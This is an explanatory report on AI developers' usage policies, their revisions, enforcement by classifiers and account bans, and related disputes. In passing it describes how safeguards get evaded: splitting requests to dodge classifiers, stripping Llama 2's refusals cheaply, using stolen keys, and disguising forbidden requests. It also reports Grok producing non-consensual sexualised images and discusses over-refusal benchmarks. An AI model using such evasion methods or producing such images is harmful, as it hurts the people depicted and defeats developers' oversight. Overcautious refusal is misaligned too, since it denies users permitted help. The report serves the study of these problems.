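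The last tier adds guidelines for certain products, whether or not they are high-risk. Chatbots that talk to the public must disclose that they are AI, and products for children have extra rules. Software listed in Anthropic's directories has its own policy. Companies that build agents, which carry out tasks through browsers and other tools, are responsible for what those agents do. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a company cannot excuse a violation by saying the agent acted on its own.

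### Tenancy law, rental applicants and arrests

Anthropic sets no conditions on using Claude for general legal information, such as how much notice a landlord usually has to give. If an advice service uses Claude to read a tenant's eviction letter and recommend contesting it, that is legal advice about a specific case, and a qualified person has to check it before the tenant sees it. This rule fits less well when the tenant shows the letter to Claude directly, because there is no adviser to check the advice.

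The letting agency wants to rank 80 people who have applied for a flat, which is a high-risk use under the heading of housing. A qualified member of staff must review the ranking and be free to change it, and the agency must tell the applicants about the AI. The exception for good news does not cover housing, so the agency needs the review even for the applicant it accepts. If Claude only applies a fixed income threshold and makes no judgement about anyone, the high-risk requirements do not apply, but the general ban on discrimination still does.

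The police force wants Claude to suggest which of several suspects to arrest. The policy bans this even if an experienced detective reviews every suggestion and makes the final decision. Officers may use Claude for legal research, but not to make or suggest decisions about investigating, charging, detaining or sentencing people.

Anthropic limits this prohibition to criminal justice, and the severity of the harm does not fully explain why. Claude may recommend how a tribunal should rule on a tenant's eviction, or whether a government should grant someone asylum, if a qualified person reviews the recommendation. Wrongly refusing someone asylum can do far more damage than a wrongful arrest that ends the same day, but the policy gives no reason for treating the two differently.

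### How the list has changed since 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) was stricter with businesses than the current version. It banned automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and made no exception for human review. It required professional review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. It also banned betting on sports, but Anthropic had removed that clause by the following June.

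The June 2024 version of Anthropic's usage policy moved hiring, housing and credit into a new high-risk tier, which then had seven areas. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that the company's products could help organisations make decisions, but that some decisions have serious consequences for individuals and need expert knowledge. The change turned a ban into a set of conditions and made clear that a company could use Claude for such decisions if it had the right reviewer. An agency that lets Claude reject tenants with no human involved still breaks the rules.

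The same version prohibited using Claude to infer emotions, sort people by biometric data or find content for a government to censor. It allowed police forces outside the United States to use Claude for office work such as summarising documents.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a separate section on computer attacks because better agents had made large-scale abuse easier. It also limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers, leaving out dealings between businesses. The 2026 version of the policy instead applies the requirements depending on whether Claude advises or decides about a specific individual, so an employer that uses it internally to set workers' shifts has to comply.

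The rules on politics have changed the most. In 2023 businesses could not use Claude for targeted election campaigns, advocacy or lobbying. The 2024 version explicitly barred users from promoting any candidate, party or position. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters, after users complained that the old rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the 2026 version also dropped the ban on personalised targeting. A party may now use Claude to tailor a letter to each voter using what it knows about them, as long as the party obeys privacy law and does not deceive or manipulate voters.

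At the same time, Anthropic expanded its rules on deception. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so it gathered them into a new one that also bans planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up. A supplement maker, for example, may not use Claude to build ten supposedly independent websites that all recommend its pills.

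Rijo notes that the list of high-risk uses no longer includes automatically published news and other media content, which had been on it since 2024. This is probably because the list now focuses on individuals, and most articles do not advise or decide about one person. The high-risk rules no longer require publishers to have a qualified person check such content or to disclose the use of AI, but the bans on disinformation remain.

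Another addition prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models, and is the only clause in the policy that protects the product from the user. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that the clause is meant for extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing. The main sanction is that Claude ends the conversation, which it has been able to do since August 2025. Anthropic has set no precise threshold and has not established that Claude can suffer.

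Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. That is fair for the deception section, but the controls on machines impose new duties, and ending the ban on voter targeting is a concession. Even a clarification can matter. Cornelißen warns software teams that once a rule is explicit, a customer or their own legal department can hold them to it.

### Overlap with EU law

Several of Anthropic's prohibitions closely resemble Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Anthropic's list of traits that users may not infer from biometric data is the same as the EU's, including the less obvious entry for trade union membership. The policy also prohibits social scoring, manipulative techniques and exploiting people because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The biometric clause took effect in June 2024, two months before the Act entered into force. Anthropic cited changing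 laws as one reason for that revision but did not name the Act.

Anthropic's ban on inferring emotions is worded similarly to the EU's and has the same medical and safety exceptions, but it covers every setting, not only work and education. It therefore prohibits a call centre from using Claude to detect anger in customers' voices, which EU law allows as a high-risk use. It is also not limited to biometric data, so it seems to cover software that infers an employee's mood from the words of an email.

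Anthropic's policy on social scoring is now more lenient than the EU's AI Act. Its 2024 policy banned rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour altogether, but the current one bans it only "without notification or their consent". Under the AI Act, an unjustified social score is illegal even with notice or consent. An EU customer who produced one would therefore also break Anthropic's general rule against illegal use.

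Anthropic's rules on policing are stricter than Article 5 because they ban predictive policing and facial recognition without the article's qualifications. The company's 2023 and 2024 policies allowed police to analyse data to locate missing people, but that exception does not appear in the current text.

### How other companies differ

Other developers' prohibitions differ from Anthropic's. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage Policies* of October 2025, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024, and the licence terms of Llama 4, a model whose weights Meta released in April 2025. Companies can revise their online policies at short notice, so later versions may differ from those compared here.

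| Matter | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2024 | Llama 4 licence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans designing, making and testing them, including targeting software and armed drones | Bans developing, buying and using them | No separate clause, but bans aiding violent extremism and illegal activity | Bans military uses and weapons development |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | Bans face databases built without consent and live biometric identification by police in public | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans espionage and collecting sensitive personal data without the right to do so |
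| Political persuasion | Allows it unless it is deceptive or disrupts elections | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Allows it unless it misleads people about democratic processes | No separate clause, but bans disinformation |
| Sexual content | Bans all explicit content | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of minors | Bans pornography, with possible exceptions such as art and education | Bans child exploitation and sexual solicitation, but not explicit content in general |

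No company is strictest on everything. Anthropic bans explicit stories about consenting adults, while OpenAI's policy has no general ban on them. OpenAI is stricter on politics. Its rules forbid a campaign manager to use ChatGPT for the campaign, while Anthropic allows the manager to ask Claude for a persuasive speech.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service and adds its own code of conduct. Since May 2024, it has barred US police departments from using the service for facial recognition.

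A company can also promise to limit its own conduct. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on national security. Google replaced its short list of forbidden applications with a commitment to manage risk, promising human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its prohibited use policy still restricts customers, but that policy has never limited which weapons or surveillance systems Google itself builds.

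OpenAI had made a similar move a year earlier. Klyman recounts that in January 2024 it reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. It kept a ban on weapons, so an army could use ChatGPT for paperwork but not to develop a bomb.

### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually puts its restrictions in the licence. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the licence of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, according to Klyman. One company's restrictions can therefore apply to thousands of products whose makers had no part in writing them.

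These terms may be hard to enforce in court. They are usually copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. A licence may also fail to bind someone who gets the model from another user. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because breaking the terms is a legal risk and they have little interest in the forbidden uses. Someone who wants to make abusive images at home has less reason to fear legal action.

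Many developers publish model weights with no list of forbidden uses. Klyman gives seven examples from 2024, including xAI's Grok-1. By the usual definition, open-source software cannot restrict what people use it for, so a developer that wants its model to count as open source cannot include such a list. Some of the most widely used open models since then have also been released without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August under the Apache licence, neither of which restricts uses. Someone who dislikes Anthropic's list can therefore often switch to a capable model that has none.

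### What the 2024 comparisons found

In April 2024, Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line and recorded which of 127 restrictions each contained. Twenty-six explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and the same number banned harassment. Only 21 explicitly mentioned child abuse material or other harm to children. Nine policies mentioned political content, seven mentioned weapons, and seven mentioned surveillance.

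The developers left out of these low counts may still have prohibited the uses through broader clauses. All 30 policies ban illegal content, for example, which includes child abuse material. Klyman counted a restriction only if its wording was nearly identical to the category, so one broad clause could prohibit as much as ten narrow ones. The counts are therefore better evidence of what companies chose to spell out than of how strict they were. Klyman suggests that the emphasis on misinformation reflects concern about politics and reputation more than an assessment of harm.

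Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The shortest, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had six. Developers of downloadable models have less control over their models than other developers, but they averaged more restrictions, 24.5 compared with 20. One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban places little burden on a developer that cannot enforce it. Many developers of downloadable models also copied the same standard licence.

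These differences make enforcement harder for companies that resell models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's policy differed from each of the other six on more than 50 of the 127 restrictions. Amazon would have had to enforce several different policies or apply the strictest version of each restriction to every model.

Yi Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) later did a broader study, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (also known as AIR 2024), of 16 company policies and eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. They identified 314 risk categories in four groups: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. The total is more than twice Klyman's earlier count partly because the study included government documents and divided the risks more finely, so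 the higher total is not evidence that the number of restrictions grew.

Both studies are now dated. All nine developers that banned political content in Klyman's study were start-ups. One of them, Anthropic, has since dropped its general ban on campaigning. Klyman's observation that companies disagree most about legal but contentious uses still fits the policies in the table above.

### Who should decide?

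Critics object that private companies are making rules for the public without being accountable to it. Klyman notes that developers also rarely disclose how they enforce those rules. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice before it lifted its ban on voter targeting, but the voters who will receive the targeted letters had no say in the change. By contrast, opponents of the EU's new bans could lobby Parliament before it voted.

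A second criticism is that usage policies shift responsibility to users who cannot bear it. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Klyman argues that it may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for maliciously spreading content that encourages self-harm, but not to hold a vulnerable person responsible for turning to a chatbot while in danger. A ban in the terms of service does little to help that person unless the developer also changes how the model responds.

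Defenders of usage policies can reply that a policy is a contract, and that a company should be free to refuse to help build weapons even where those weapons are legal. Companies can also act before legislators do. Anthropic prohibited emotion recognition about eight months before the EU's ban applied. Customers also have some influence, as Anthropic's concession to policy researchers in 2025 shows.

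This is a better defense of a company's right to refuse business than of the way companies write their rules. Customers can complain or switch to a competitor, but the people a customer tracks, scores or targets usually cannot, because they have no contract with the developer. They depend on the developer's goodwill or the law to protect their interests.

Governments could demand more from these policies without writing them. The EU AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models disclose their acceptable use policies to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman observes that the Act does not require developers to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use. China's guidance of February 2024 goes much further, listing 31 risks that developers must address in their rules, including false information and "subvert[ing] state power". Two of the three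 Chinese developers in Klyman's study had copied such language into their policies. A public authority set these rules, but they also prohibit political dissent, so government control alone does not solve the problem. Companies could answer more of the criticism, without waiting for a law, by publishing the reasons for each change and consulting the people affected.

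## How do companies enforce their lists, and how well does it work?

Companies enforce their usage policies mainly by training models to refuse, scanning conversations automatically and suspending accounts. Anthropic uses all three methods to enforce its ban on deceptive campaigns, which covers invented personas and fake news sites. The ban would apply, for example, if a public relations firm asked Claude to write 500 comments from imaginary residents who support a new mine.

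### From a written rule to a banned account

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how staff draft a rule by considering how likely a misuse is, how widely it could spread and what kind of harm it could do. Outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety then test the models with difficult prompts, and staff revise the policy based on the results. Before the 2024 US election, specialists tested for cases where Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed voters to a more reliable source.

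Policy staff also discuss which requests the model should decline with the engineers who fine-tune it. The engineers can adjust the reward model, which scores answers during training. If the firm openly asks for 500 fake residents, Claude should refuse. Before release, Anthropic tests Claude with obvious violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. After testing showed that a tool for operating a computer could help spammers, Anthropic added a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

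Once the model is in use, separate models called classifiers monitor conversations as they happen, each designed to detect a particular kind of violation. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions or, in a few cases, stop the answer completely.

The firm might avoid these measures by asking for one comment at a time, since each request would look ordinary on its own. Anthropic therefore summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal that one account has written comments from hundreds of supposed "local residents". Investigators also compare accounts with outside information, such as reports from other companies.

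If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. It commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but makes no general commitment to report fake comments. Anthropic also uses investigators' findings to revise the policy. Its October 2026 revision drew on a year of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

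### The base-rate problem

Most violations are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. If 100 out of a million conversations break a rule, a classifier that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations will find 99 violations but also flag about 5,000 innocent conversations. Fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations are real violations. If the company banned everyone it flagged, about 50 innocent users would lose their accounts for each offender.

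The result depends heavily on how common the violation is. If 10,000 of the million conversations broke the rule, the same classifier would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 others, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A classifier that works well against a common violation such as spam may therefore be a poor basis for banning people who seem to be planning an attack, which is much rarer.

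Companies deal with this by checking in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier rereads only the roughly 5,100 flagged conversations. It correctly flags 95% of the real violations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That leaves about 94 violations and 100 false alarms, few enough for people to read. However, the second check misses five more violations. It also helps this much only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag crime fiction, for example, many of the false alarms will remain.

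Anthropic combines classifiers that block answers in real time with more powerful ones that later look for attempts to get around the blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an early version increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computing power. The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing power. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

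Staging also lets a company match its response to how confident it is that a user broke the rules. This matters because wrongly closing an account can stop a small firm's product from working, while wrongly blocking an answer may delay a user by a few minutes.

### Blocked answers and verified access

This arithmetic is why Anthropic does not treat a blocked answer as a violation in itself. If the first classifier in the example blocked every conversation it flagged, 98% of the blocked users would have done nothing wrong. A classifier also cannot determine whether a security tester has the network owner's permission.

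Anthropic offers a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers these blocks. Applicants who meet a programme's criteria can do work that the system would block for unverified users. OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

Verification is better at establishing who someone is than what they will do. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them. The attacker also claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the victims. This person might well have passed a check of professional credentials. Other criminals have tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes, so companies still need to monitor the people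 they have verified.

### What the published figures show

Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
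| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's total combines bans for fraud or malware with bans for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so the jump in 2026 does not mean that eight times as many people tried to do something harmful. The higher share of successful appeals suggests that the company banned more people by mistake, although more lenient reviewers would have the same effect. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the others deserved their ban.

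The number of violations a company reports depends heavily on how it looks for them, as reports of child sexual abuse material show. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2025, when it described matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 pieces and described using classifiers as well. Some of the increase probably came from better detection, since fingerprint matching cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued.

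Enforcement also costs the company money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in a filing with the US securities regulator that customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow growth. The potential loss of revenue is a reason not to rely only on a company's own account of how strictly it enforces its policy.

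### The threat reports

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish investigations of particular offenders. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any program the products detected. Another group searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security software. Its members probably lived in Changsha, China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so the regional restriction had not kept them out.

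Anthropic found that attackers of all kinds now let AI agents carry out much of an operation, while people choose the targets and review what the agents steal. Technical skill has therefore become a poor clue to who is behind an attack. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour of the most dangerous users. Two thirds of those accounts had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

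Bans work less well when offenders use other people's accounts. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen access keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The traffic appeared to Anthropic to come from the keys' owners. Closing such an account cuts off the victim too, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but only after the activist had taken the records.

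OpenAI's recent reports focus on one or two campaigns at a time. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the Russian operation set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The recruits wrote much of what the centre published. OpenAI could close the accounts, but it had no control over the centre or its staff.

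Another OpenAI investigation concerned the rule against copying its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer, which could help someone train a rival model. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 accounts were involved. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, and the company announced the disruption on 30 September.

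None of these reports can show how much misuse the companies miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use several platforms and AI models in one operation, so each company sees only part of it. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying. The safeguards may have worked, few offenders may have had access, or Anthropic may have failed to notice the misuse.

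A company could estimate what it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is a violation, as in the example above, reviewers would have to read 10,000 private conversations to find about one violation, and even more if the classifier had already caught most of them. Planting known violations and counting how many the system catches would take less work, but it would only test for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

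### Do models follow written policies?

Researchers can test a model's refusals without access to a company's logs. Yi Zeng and colleagues turned the 314 risk categories they had collected from laws and company policies into a test called *AIR-Bench 2024*. Its 5,694 prompts include three versions of each request: one in plain language, one in dialect or slang, and one that appeals to authority. Another AI model graded each answer, giving full marks for a refusal, half marks for an ambiguous answer and none for compliance. The refusal rate ranged from about 15% for DBRX, a downloadable model from Databricks, to roughly 90% for the most cautious Claude 3 model.

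Those models are long outdated, but the results also show a problem with the method. The models refused less often when asked for advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine. AIR-Bench counts giving such advice as a failure, but most company policies allow it under certain conditions, such as review by a doctor, which cannot be determined from a single prompt. The benchmark would also give a perfect score to a model that refused every request.

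AILuminate, a safety test that the industry consortium MLCommons described in a 2025 paper, uses 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It keeps half of them secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It grades most systems by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models, so a "good" grade means roughly as safe as comparable systems.

Choi and colleagues' *COMPASS* (2026) came closer to testing whether models obey a written policy. The researchers gave seven models the rules of invented organisations in eight industries, including lists of what each organisation's chatbot may and may not discuss. The models handled more than 95% of the legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of forbidden requests that users had disguised. The models read these business rules in their instructions, so they would not necessarily fail as often on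 rules that developers train into them, such as those on bioweapons. Still, the result suggests that a company should not expect to enforce its list just by pasting it into a chatbot's instructions.

Anthropic's own tests produced much better results. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated influence operations over several messages, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The longer test probably better reflects the behavior of a determined offender, who will not stop after one refusal. Both models have additional monitoring in actual use.

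Anthropic included legitimate requests because a model can also refuse too much. Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless prompts for *XSTest*, many of which contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Cui and colleagues (2025) later used AI to generate 80,000 harmless prompts for *OR-Bench*, and found that existing models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The newer classifiers described above suggest that developers can improve on this tradeoff.

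### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children when its chatbot Grok began publishing sexualised images on a large scale. In late December 2025, the social network X, which belonged to xAI, gave users an easy way to have Grok edit pictures in posts. People replied to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly.

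The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The campaign group did not examine the prompts, so its total includes an unknown number of images of adults who consented or do not exist. Both estimates are still far too high to be explained by a few users exploiting an obscure gap in the safeguards.

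On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop everyone from using Grok on X to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same kinds of request.

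That comparison strongly suggests that the images were preventable. The failure came before detection, when xAI released a product that did not follow its own written rule. Grok posted the images under its own name on its owner's network, so detecting them was not the main difficulty.

The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry two weeks later. The affair helped bring about the EU's new ban on intimate images.

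### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for such surveillance. The unit had stored recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

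Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees protested. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review with help from the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers relied on the company's financial records, internal documents and messages, which showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. They did not open the stored recordings, because Microsoft promises customers that it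 will not look at their content.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article. Microsoft withdrew the unit's access to a service about seven weeks after that article, but this probably did not stop the surveillance. The ministry also kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

This case depended on journalists and leaked documents, because Microsoft promises its customers confidentiality and does not scan their files for evidence of mass surveillance. That promise is reasonable, because it also protects a hospital that stores patient records on Azure. But Microsoft's own business records later supported parts of the story, and the company could presumably have examined them sooner.

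### When anyone can download the model

Most of these methods stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer scan users' conversations or close their accounts. Users can also remove any filter the developer supplies with the model.

Gade and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 removing the refusals from a version of Llama 2 while keeping its general abilities. Before release, a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is better suited to prohibitions that involve specialist knowledge, such as biology, than to a ban on fake reviews, because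 a model that can write a genuine restaurant review can also write a fake one.

Another company that hosts the model can still do some enforcement. A cloud provider that runs it can scan requests and suspend customers, and a site such as Hugging Face can take down a version made to digitally undress people in photos.

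## What happens when a government wants a use that the developer forbids?

A government that dislikes a developer's usage policy can do more than complain or switch suppliers, as a company might, because it also makes rules that bind the developer. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to lift two bans on military uses of Claude. The bans mattered because the government's rules for its own AI use leave room for both uses.

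### The limits governments set for themselves

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security, along with a presidential memorandum. The framework forbids agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. It also bars AI from making the final decision on an asylum claim, and requires a person to stay involved in every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

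Some entries on the list allow a use under certain conditions. For example, an agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only if it has rigorously tested the system and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. Neither the framework nor a 2023 Pentagon directive bans autonomous weapons, although the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

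The framework's current force is uncertain. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. Neither step repealed the framework, but agencies may no longer follow it, and outsiders would struggle to check because much of the work is classified.

For most other federal work, the rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 and that appears to still be in force. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For instance, an agency that uses AI to help decide disability benefits must test the system beforehand, assess its impact and monitor it in use. It must also train its staff, keep a person accountable, offer a way to appeal and consider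 feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop using a non-compliant system unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum has no list of banned uses and does not cover national security systems.

The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security systems holds even when a private contractor supplies them. If a police force later uses such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies.

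### The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's general usage policy would rule out much of what an army might want from Claude, including targeting software and "battlefield management". But Anthropic may tailor the restrictions by contract to the missions and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to the possible harm. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish these contracts, so readers cannot rely on the public version to know what a government may do.

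Anthropic first described such exceptions in June 2024. It allowed some agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to a federal court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lethal autonomous warfare would include Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the weapon itself.

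Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans, so they worked only if the Pentagon kept its promise. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene. Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. The bans caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

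### How the negotiations failed

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

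On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

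Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designations, made under two different laws, on 4 March. That morning Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

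### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under one of the laws.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
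| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
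| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

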